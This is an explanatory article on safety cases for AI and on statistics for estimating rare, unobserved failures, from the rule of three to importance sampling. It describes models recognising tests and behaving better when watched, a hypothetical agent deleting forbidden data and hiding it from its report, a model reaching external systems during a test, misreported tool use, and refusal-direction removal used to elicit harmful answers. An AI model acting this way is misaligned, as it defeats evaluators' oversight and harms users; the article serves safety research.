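# Arguing about the likelihood of AI failures that have never been observed

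## Safety cases and failures nobody has seen

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and rail have written them for decades, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems have taken an interest in them since about 2024. A developer who writes one usually has to say how likely some failure is, such as a model helping a stranger build a weapon or quietly sabotaging its users' work. Often nobody has seen that failure happen, so the developer has no past cases to count and has to estimate its likelihood some other way.

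### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts of a safety case: the objectives a system has to meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds. The developer bears the burden of proof because the system is initially assumed to be unsafe. The conclusion also has to be about outcomes, so a developer who has run the best available tests or followed every design standard must still argue that serious harm is unlikely enough.

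The argument in a safety case can be drawn as a tree of claims. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) draws one for the risk that a model helps people carry out cyberattacks. The top claim, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk once released, is too vague to test, so the paper splits it into narrower claims. One is that the model does not make someone with technical training but no security expertise as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weak points in critical national infrastructure. No laboratory can test that directly either, so practice exercises stand in for real attacks. Anyone can check the result at the bottom of the tree, which is that the model scored no higher than the apprentice on the exercises.

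Mostly two kinds of argument link the levels. Decomposition breaks a claim into parts, which works only if no part is missing. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, in this case attacks with exercises, and the two must be similar enough for the argument to hold. Goemans and colleagues include these conditions in the tree as claims, so that critics can challenge them. They also mark defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or badly supported.

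### From reactors to language models

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety at that time mostly meant following rules about product design. According to Buhl and colleagues, a run of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s weakened confidence in that approach, because the rules gave companies little reason to assess their own systems as a whole. The clearest case is the British offshore oil industry, where a public inquiry recommended safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (Health and Safety Executive, 1995) describes the law that followed, which required each operator to write its own safety case and allowed prosecution if the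 operator ignored the procedures it had described. Similar regulations for the railways came in 1994. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) later reviewed the practice across industries and considered whether hospitals should adopt it as well.

It is harder to establish whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way. They note that most practitioners think safety cases work, while critics blame them for a false sense of assurance. The lack of evidence is unsurprising, because the accidents are so rare that an industry could wait decades for a fair comparison.

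*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early framework for AI with four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that people can defer to the judgement of AI advisers on the matter. Inability is the simplest argument, and Goemans and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers mostly relied on it. It becomes harder to make as models improve. For example, a coding agent, a model that runs commands on a computer by itself, can delete files. Its developer has to argue that it will not, or that something will stop it, and both are claims about likelihood.

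Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety policies. Legal requirements also push developers in this direction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses catastrophic and "systemic" risks under a Californian statute and the EU's AI Act.

The most recent push for safety cases came out of an incident at OpenAI. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. It also reported that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company now holds that developers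 should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run with the most capable models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

The guidelines mostly specify who checks what, as 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The team behind a training run has to cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses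 automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert by a deadline.

These rules cover earlier stages of development than most previous work on AI safety cases, which dealt with the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition of safety engineering, had criticized that focus. They argue that in much of the AI literature, a system is considered safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it at the end. Aircraft engineers instead trust an aircraft because of decisions made throughout its design, and the absence of crashes in test flights is only one piece of evidence among many.

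### Three ways to find nothing

If a developer looks for a failure and finds none, the system may be safe. There are three other possible explanations, and each requires different evidence.

A *rare failure* is one that today's system can produce, but too rarely to appear in testing. Suppose a customer-service chatbot gives out another customer's address once in five million conversations. A company that tests it on 50,000 conversations has a one per cent chance of seeing this. The tests are sound but too few, so the company needs either many more of them or a statistical method that extracts more information from each one.

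A *hidden failure* is one that tests miss, either because the system behaves differently during testing or because nobody can recognise the failure. For example, a model might write careful code when it notices that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and careless code for paying customers. Running ten times as many tests of the same sort would produce more reassuring results without showing whether the model has this failure. The developer needs evidence about the tests themselves, especially how likely they were to catch the failure if it existed. According to 卜's account of its guidelines, OpenAI wants to track whether models in training recognise a test and adjust to it.

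A *failure under new conditions* needs abilities, access or circumstances that have not existed yet. An office assistant that can only draft emails cannot leak the company's contracts, but it could if someone later connected it to the document store. No test of the present system, however large or well disguised, will produce this failure, because its present frequency is zero. The OpenAI incident of August may have been of this kind, if earlier models lacked the skill to reach outside systems.

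Here the evidence has to come from reasoning about what will change and from limits on what the safety case covers. Buhl and colleagues sketch such a limit for an imaginary model. Their case allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, plus a set amount of further training. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer has to write a new case. Goemans and colleagues face the same problem with new forms of cyberattack, which nobody can list beforehand. They rely on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the case, and an ability to respond quickly. Feakins and colleagues object that the Goemans template attaches this evidence directly to the claim of "no risk", with no argument in between. The objection has substance because good monitoring shows only that a developer would notice a new kind of attack and could limit the damage. The developer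 would need a separate argument to show that the attack is unlikely.

### Stating the failure so that it can have a probability

A claim about a possible failure has a definite probability only if it specifies four things: the event, the threshold of harm above which it counts, the population of uses in which it could occur, and the period. "The agent might destroy data" does not specify how much data, in whose hands, or over what period, so two people who both give it a probability of one per cent may mean quite different things.

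In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or more per year of causing any event with at least 1,000 deaths. The scope sets the population, which is anyone with a free online account. The probability depends on the choice of event, death threshold, period and population. A lower threshold includes more events, and a model that serves a billion people has more occasions to fail than one that serves a laboratory.

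Goemans and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that sketch, declined to set a number. They argue that nobody can yet measure AI risk reliably against a numerical threshold, and that tying test scores to one would suggest a rigour that does not exist. That seems right for mass-casualty events, because no test result can be converted into a probability of one in ten million a year. The argument is weaker for smaller failures in products that people use millions of times, because the developer can count the uses and at least work out how far its testing falls short.

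### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, with invented figures, companies use a coding agent to maintain their software. The event its developer fears is that the agent might delete production data (the live data a business runs on) after being told to leave it alone, then omit the deletion from its report. The threshold is the deletion of any amount of data. The population is every run that customers start, 10 million a month, and the period is a year. The agent has never done this in 20,000 test runs. The developer has decided to tolerate one such event in the year's 120 million runs, or about 8.3 per billion runs.

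*Exposure* is the number of occasions on which a failure could happen, and it is much greater in use than in testing. Customers complete 20,000 runs in under an hour and a half.

If p is the chance of failure in a single run, the chance that the run goes well is 1 − p. The chance that N runs all go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, provided that the runs are independent and p is the same in each. So the chance of at least one failure in N uses is

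1 − (1 − p)^N

At the tolerated rate, the chance of at least one such deletion is about 8 per cent in a month of use and 63 per cent in a year. The yearly figure is not 100 per cent because an average of one event a year allows for years with none and years with two or three. A developer who meant that the event should probably never happen has set the wrong target. To keep the chance in a year below one per cent, p would have to be about one in 12 billion, a hundred times stricter. In the 20,000 test runs, an agent exactly at the tolerated limit would have about a one in 6,000 chance of making such a deletion, so it would almost certainly pass.

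The proviso about independence matters because failures can cluster. A faulty software update, for example, could cause forty deletions in one afternoon after years without any. For the same average failure rate, clustering makes a year with any failures less likely but much worse.

The number p may be a *frequency* or a *degree of belief*. A frequency describes the agent's behaviour. Here it is the share of runs, over a long stretch of use, in which the agent deletes the data, as in "The agent does this in one run in 120 million." A degree of belief measures how confident someone is, on the evidence they have, that a claim is true, as in "There is a one per cent chance that the agent has this tendency." The agent either has the tendency or lacks it, so the one per cent describes the state of someone's knowledge.

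A low failure rate and a low probability that an agent fails at all are easy to confuse because they can produce the same average. Suppose two developers each run an agent 120 million times a year. The first knows that its agent causes a deletion in one run in 120 million, so it expects one deletion a year and has a 63 per cent chance of at least one. The second is 99 per cent sure that its agent never causes a deletion, and gives the remaining one per cent to the possibility that it does so once in 1.2 million runs, or a hundred times a year. The second developer also expects an average of one deletion a year, or 8.3 per billion runs, but its chance of seeing any in a year is only about one per cent. If it does see one, it should probably expect many more.

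Both agents meet the target as written, but their developers should do different things next. The second developer could find out which of the two agents it has by investigating further. The first already knows, and can lower its figure only by changing the agent or what the agent is permitted to access.

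## What a record without failures shows

The invented coding agent has completed 20,000 test runs without deleting any data that its users had put off limits. If the tests resemble real use and nobody missed a failure, its developer can work out which failure rates this record rules out, though it rules out fewer than one might expect from 20,000 runs.

### The rule of three

As before, n independent runs all go well with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of failure in one run. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean record would be, and by convention statisticians reject any p that gave the record less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest p that survives satisfies

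(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular disastrous complication, and says that it holds for more than about 30 patients. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out only death rates above 3 per cent.

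For the coding agent, 3/20,000 is 1.5 in 10,000. With 10 million customer runs a month, that rate would mean 1,500 deletions a month. The true figure could be zero, but the tests can't rule out 1,500. Showing that the agent meets the tolerated rate of one in 120 million would take about 360 million runs without a deletion. That is 18,000 times as many as the developer has, and equals three years of use by all customers.

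The "95 per cent" describes the method. If the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than 5 per cent of test programmes of this size would find no failures. A 95 per cent probability that this agent's rate is below the bound is a different claim. It expresses a degree of belief, which depends on what the developer thought before testing.

### How much the starting belief matters

In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the evidence is considered. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession uses a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under this rule, the chance of failure in the next run after s failures in n runs is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For the agent, that chance is 1 in 20,002, which would mean about 500 deletions a month.

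Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives (s + ½)/(n + 1). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI use it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to turn test counts into forecasts. For the agent, it gives 1 in 40,002, or about 250 deletions a month. Both priors are conventional ways to assume very little, yet their estimates differ by a factor of two.

Both are Beta priors. A Beta(a, b) prior works roughly as if the developer had already seen a failures and b successes, so after n clean runs the expected failure rate is a/(a + b + n). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), which gives even odds that the agent destroys data in more than half its runs, and nobody believes that. A developer who trusts its training methods might start from Beta(1, 119,999,999), whose average is exactly the tolerated rate. After 20,000 clean runs, its estimate is 1 in 120,020,000.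 This meets the target, but so did the estimate before testing, and the runs lowered it by less than 0.02 per cent.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should be candid rather than conservative, and put everything they know into the prior. It warns that a cautious upper bound can lead to bad decisions when someone uses it in a later calculation. For example, a developer who budgets for 1,500 deletions a month is treating a nearly worst case as the forecast, and may spend money on preventing deletions that would be better spent on another failure. The advice is sound where people have relevant experience, as surgeons usually do. People may have little experience with a new kind of AI agent, in which case their candid prior is mostly opinion.

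### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Some flight-control software has to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing that by the rule of three would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years. Testing each part of the software separately doesn't help much, because someone would then have to show, to the same precision, that the parts don't fail together.

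Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements of this kind prompted their best-known paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They had concluded there that the requirements often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. The requirements remained demanding afterwards. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, mention railway signalling applications that apparently require less than one failure in a trillion hours.

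Bishop and colleagues also describe a case in which engineers got around this problem. The software for shutting down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. In the early 1990s the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the software was backed up by a simpler hardware system, for which a stronger reliability claim could be made. Testing can support the one in 1,000 figure, since 4,602 demands without a failure give 99 per cent confidence in it. Regulators accepted the figure on other evidence, and later tests supported it.

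The coding agent's developer could do something similar by keeping backups that the agent cannot reach, so that less depends on the agent. The developer would also gather evidence faster after release than aircraft makers do, because its customers complete millions of runs a month. However, any failures in the meantime would harm those customers.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bishop and colleagues examine an argument they had met in practice. An expert is 99 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and concludes that it is safe to treat the rate as one in 1,000. But the expert hasn't said how often the system might fail if that belief is wrong, which has a one per cent chance. In the worst case it would fail every time, and the overall chance of failure on the next demand would be just over one per cent, ten times the supposedly cautious figure. Failure-free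 tests help a great deal here, because even one rules out a system that always fails.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* builds on this idea. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a 90 per cent chance that the rate is below some value. Many priors fit those beliefs. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes how the assessor then updates all of them on the test record and reports the lowest resulting confidence in the claim.

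An assessor who assumes less about the prior needs more failure-free demands. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants to be 99 per cent sure that software will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below one in a million, above one in 10,000, and in between. Under the least favourable prior that matches those probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 failure-free demands.

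In the running example, suppose the developer is 90 per cent sure that the agent has no tendency at all to delete forbidden data, and will say nothing about the other 10 per cent. After n clean runs, the chance of failure in the next run is at most the largest value, over all rates x, of

0.1 × x(1 − x)^n / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − x)^n)

For n = 20,000, the worst x is about one in 19,000. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure in testing, and a much lower one would do less harm. The result is about 2 in a million, over 200 times the tolerated rate.

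Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst prior depends on the claim. If the developer asks instead about a whole year of 120 million runs, the worst case becomes a failure rate of about one in 14 million. At that rate, the 20,000 tests would almost certainly show no deletions, but customers would almost certainly see at least one during the year. The guaranteed chance of a year without a deletion is therefore 90.01 per cent, a hundredth of a percentage point higher than the developer believed before the tests.

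A single failure in testing would reduce that guarantee to zero, because the agent would have the fault and nothing the developer has said rules out that it nearly always fails. An assessor needs more detailed beliefs to learn anything useful from a record that includes failures. Salako and Muhammad point to earlier work showing that, after a problem is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. Under the uniform prior, one failure raises the number of demands in their example from 4,602 to 9,229. AI developers who train away each bad behaviour they find face the same choice.

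The method still assumes that the runs are independent, and according to Salako and Muhammad, even small departures from independence can matter a lot. It also requires evidence for the 90 per cent figure. For conventional software, that evidence might be a mathematical proof or a detailed analysis of the code. Similar evidence is harder to find for a neural network, because nobody wrote down its behaviour line by line.

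### The Space Shuttle before Challenger

The Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a vehicle before Challenger broke up on the next flight, in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew near 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that at management's rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

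The record of 24 flights without a failure could not settle the disagreement. The exact upper bound for n = 24 is about 12 per cent, far above both figures. A clean record of that length had a 79 per cent chance of happening if the engineers were right and an almost 100 per cent chance if management was, so it favoured management by only about 1.3 to 1, while the accident favoured the engineers by 1,000 to 1.

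NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support management's number from its flight record alone. Management's confidence therefore had to rest on other grounds, and the record gave some reason for doubt, because engineers had found eroded seals in booster rockets recovered after flights. The programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

### Failures that the tests would have missed

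The arithmetic so far has assumed that a failure would be noticed if it occurred during testing. For hidden failures, the developer has to estimate the *detection probability*, d, which is the probability that the tests would reveal the tendency if the agent had it. Let q be the developer's probability, before testing, that the agent has the tendency.

A clean record can come about in two ways. Either the agent has the tendency and the tests missed it, with probability q(1 − d), or it has no such tendency, with probability 1 − q. Together these make 1 − qd. After a clean record, the probability that the agent has the tendency is therefore

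q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If q is 10 per cent and d is 0.9, the probability that the tendency is present falls to about 1 per cent. If d is only 0.3, it falls to about 7 per cent, and if the tests could never have caught the tendency, it stays at 10 per cent.

The philosopher Elliott Sober discusses this reasoning in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), using the search for fossils intermediate between two living species as one example. Failing to find one is some evidence against a common ancestor, but it may be very weak, because fossils are so rare that searchers would often find nothing even if the ancestor had existed. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is strictly correct only when d is zero.

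For a rare failure, d grows with the number of tests. The second developer in the earlier example assigned a one per cent probability to a tendency that causes a deletion once in 1.2 million runs. If the tendency exists, twenty thousand tests have a 1.7 per cent chance of revealing it, so a clean result lowers the developer's estimate only from one per cent to 0.98 per cent. Twelve million tests would almost certainly reveal the tendency if it existed. For a hidden failure, more tests of the same kind may leave d unchanged.

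### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness lowers d if a model both recognises a test and behaves better because of it. There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each family of closed models scored highest. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which scores reached 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, the category that includes the coding agent.

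Ordinary benchmarks are even easier to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. In its reasoning, it cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

These figures show what a model can do when asked, which is probably more than it does unprompted. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned 26.8 per cent of the time in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Counting such remarks probably underestimates how often models recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open models differed between test prompts and real ones, while at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no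 sign of awareness.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses an experiment in which researchers suppressed features inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that open models' stated awareness of being tested made them look safer than they were.

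On the other side, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who describe recognising a test and acting on that recognition as abilities that vary independently. Knecht and colleagues' finding is only partly reassuring, because it concerns awareness that models put into words. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that a model might act on recognition it never mentions, and anyone who monitors only its output would miss this.

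A developer can at least calculate how far test recognition could raise the upper bound. If the coding agent recognised 99 per cent of its tests and always behaved well in those, only 200 of the 20,000 runs would be informative. The upper bound would rise from 1.5 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 100, or 150,000 deletions a month. The mixed results on behaviour give no reason to assume this pessimistic extreme, but they don't justify counting all 20,000 runs at full value either. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often talked about being tested.

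More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told that they were in real use still put the probability of a test at 15 to 55 per cent. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers simulated audits, in which one model plays the user and the computer system while another is tested. The auditing model revised each of its moves after criticism from a copy of the tested model. Before this change, the four tested models judged an audit more realistic than a real conversation in only 1 to 14 per cent of comparisons. Afterwards they did so in 6 to 26 per cent, still well short of the 50 per cent that would mean they could not tell the difference.

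Concerning behaviour rose in three of the four models and fell in GPT-5.5. Awareness alone can't explain this, because the realistic audits also contained different situations. They hid harm in routine work instead of demanding it bluntly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often went along with it. They also left out the stark scenarios in which GPT-5.5 had taken drastic steps such as emailing a regulator.

Some of a model's suspicion that it is being tested may be impossible to remove. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates awareness that comes from the test environment from awareness that comes from the task. Better engineering can make the environment look real, but a model may reasonably suspect any high-stakes task that it seldom meets in ordinary use. For example, an agent that finds a live database next to an instruction not to touch it could well conclude that it is being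 tested.

### Tests that differ from use

A record without failures can mislead even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. Suppose the agent can delete forbidden data only when it has access to a live database, which is true of 2 per cent of customer runs but only 20 of the 20,000 tests. This difference is called distribution shift, and the total number of tests does not reveal it. The 20 relevant tests, all without failures, allow a failure rate of up to 14 per cent in such runs. Customers start 200,000 such runs a month, so the record is compatible with up to about 28,000 deletions a month rather than 1,500.

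Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by building tests from real use. They took 1.3 million past ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 per cent of these simulated conversations as tests, close to the rate for real conversations. The method's forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of what happened after release.

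The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later counted 35.2. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, they estimated, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users asked for mattered less.

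Coding agents are harder to simulate, because the result of each command depends on the state of files and servers. In another experiment, on sessions by OpenAI staff, a second model simulated the responses to the agent's commands. A judging model mistook the simulated sessions for real ones 49.5 per cent of the time when the second model had the original code and records of past responses, and 11.6 per cent of the time when it did not.

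Williams and colleagues also set a bound on kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had yet described. Their audit found nothing new in about 700,000 real replies, and they concluded that no new kind occurred in more than 0.00286 per cent of replies. The rule of three would give a figure nearly seven times lower. Theirs is higher because they assume that the audit reliably detects a new behaviour only once it has appeared ten times, and because they allow for as many as ten new kinds at once. The main support for this assumption about detection probability is that the audit, run afterwards on older data, found the calculator habit, which was fairly common.

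Even so, 0.00286 per cent is about 3,400 times the rate the coding agent's developer has decided to tolerate. For failures that rare, Williams and colleagues suggest choosing conversations in which failures are more likely, then correcting the estimate for that choice. This is the idea behind importance sampling.

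## Estimating rare outputs by making them common

Suppose the coding agent deletes forbidden data in 2 of every 10 million runs. Its customers would suffer two deletions a month, 24 times the tolerated rate, but the developer's 20,000 test runs would have a 99.6 per cent chance of showing none. The developer would need 500 million runs to see a hundred deletions by ordinary testing, which is about as many runs as all its customers make in four years. Importance sampling can produce a comparable estimate from about a thousand runs.

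### Sampling and reweighting

The runs come from a changed distribution in which the failure is common, called the *proposal distribution*. For a coding agent, it could be an altered copy of the agent that tends to ignore instructions. Let x stand for one complete run, including every command and message. The real agent produces that run with probability p(x), and the altered agent produces it with probability q(x). The method has five steps:

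1. Choose a proposal that fails often.
2. Sample N runs from it.
3. Check each run for the failure.
4. Give each failing run the weight p(x)/q(x), and every other run zero.
5. Add up the results and divide by N.

If the altered agent produces a particular failing run 500,000 times as often as the real agent does, that run counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. On average, this weighting exactly cancels the effect of the alteration, so the result estimates the real agent's failure rate.

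In the running example, the altered agent fails in 10 per cent of its runs, and the average weight of a failing run is 2 in a million. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.000002, which is 2 in 10 million, or two events a month.

The developer can calculate the weights because a language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The developer runs both versions of the agent on the same text, takes the ratio of the probabilities they assign to each token the agent wrote, and multiplies these ratios to get the weight. The computer's replies to the agent's commands don't affect the weight, because they are equally likely whichever version issued the command.

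Small differences between the two versions compound over a long run. With 500 tokens, an average ratio of 0.974 per token gives a weight of about 2 in a million. With 5,000 tokens, two failing runs whose average per-token ratios differ by 0.5% have weights that differ by a factor of nearly 70 billion. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on the run with the largest weight.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If r is the proposal's failure rate, and D is the variance of the weights among failing runs divided by the square of their mean, the squared relative error of the estimate is

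(1 − r + D) / (rN)

With 1,000 runs, a 10 per cent failure rate and equal weights, the standard error is about 9.5 per cent of the estimate. If D is 10, the standard error rises to 33 per cent. The ideal proposal would always fail, and would produce failing runs in the same proportions as the real agent. Every weight would equal the true failure rate, so a single run would be enough. Nobody can build that proposal without already knowing the true failure rate, so the practical methods all try to approximate it.

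### Rare inputs to small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea in a setting where they could check their estimates. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model always chose its most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input. The "failure" was the model choosing a particular token that had no relevance to safety.

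The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, including jumbled English words, hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code ending in a colon, and "He screamed" or "She screamed" followed by random capitals. For each model and kind of input, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure how often the model output each token. They then picked up to 256 target tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few to expect even one example of the most common target. The rarest targets appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so their measured rates are rough.

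Their first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), changes how often each token appears at each position in the input. It first draws a batch of 256 inputs from the original distribution. For each input, it calculates the gradient of the target's logit, the score from which the model derives the target's probability. The gradient approximates how much each possible replacement token would raise that score. ITGIS averages these effects over the batch, makes tokens that raise the score more likely, and draws another batch. After 256 batches, it averages the importance sampling estimates from all of them.

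ITGIS treats each position separately, so it can miss combinations. If the model output the target only when the last two input tokens matched, changing either position alone would not capture the pattern. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) favours whole inputs that give the target a high score. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, and at each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit high-scoring inputs in the right proportions. It discards the first third of the walk, which still depends on the starting point, and reweights the rest.

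Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step in MHIS from a method for finding jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safety training. They point out that any method of searching for bad inputs can become an importance sampler, as long as someone can calculate the weights.

They scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. If p is now the true probability and q the estimate, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

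A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. This suits safety work, where an underestimate is usually the more dangerous error. The table gives the average loss over the eight kinds of input. Its first row shows the best constant guess, which does about as well as ordinary sampling could. The second row shows the better of two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity without needing an example of the failure.

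| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation from activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat the others on average at every model size. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the larger two, which Wu and Hilton attribute to interactions between tokens mattering more in larger models. Even MHIS was far from precise. An estimate would have a loss of 1.48 if it were nearly four times too low or eleven times too high.

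The scores also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Many raw estimates were zero, for which the loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the known rates of other tokens. The developer of a real system would not have those known rates. The failures it fears would also involve more than a single token, since it could block that token.

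### Whole answers from larger models

In 2026 several groups moved on to studying complete answers. They fix the prompt and study how the reply varies, because models usually pick each token partly by chance and can refuse a request thousands of times before complying.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

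Their proposal is an unsafe version of the same model. They average the model's internal activity over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then take the difference between the averages. This difference is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to refusing. Removing part of it makes the model more willing to comply.

To stop the weights from varying too much, Angell and colleagues then bring the unsafe model closer to the original. They blend the two models' token probabilities, and after a set number of tokens they let the original model finish the answer. From that point every ratio is exactly one, so the weight stops changing. They choose the settings with an automatic search over a tenth of the requests, then use the same proposal for all the requests.

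This method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and gave close to the same estimates. 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for hallucination and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Angell and colleagues checked their results against only 10,000 direct samples per prompt. If a prompt's true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of its samples will be harmful, and Angell and colleagues left out prompts for which this happened. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low for 10,000 direct samples to confirm.

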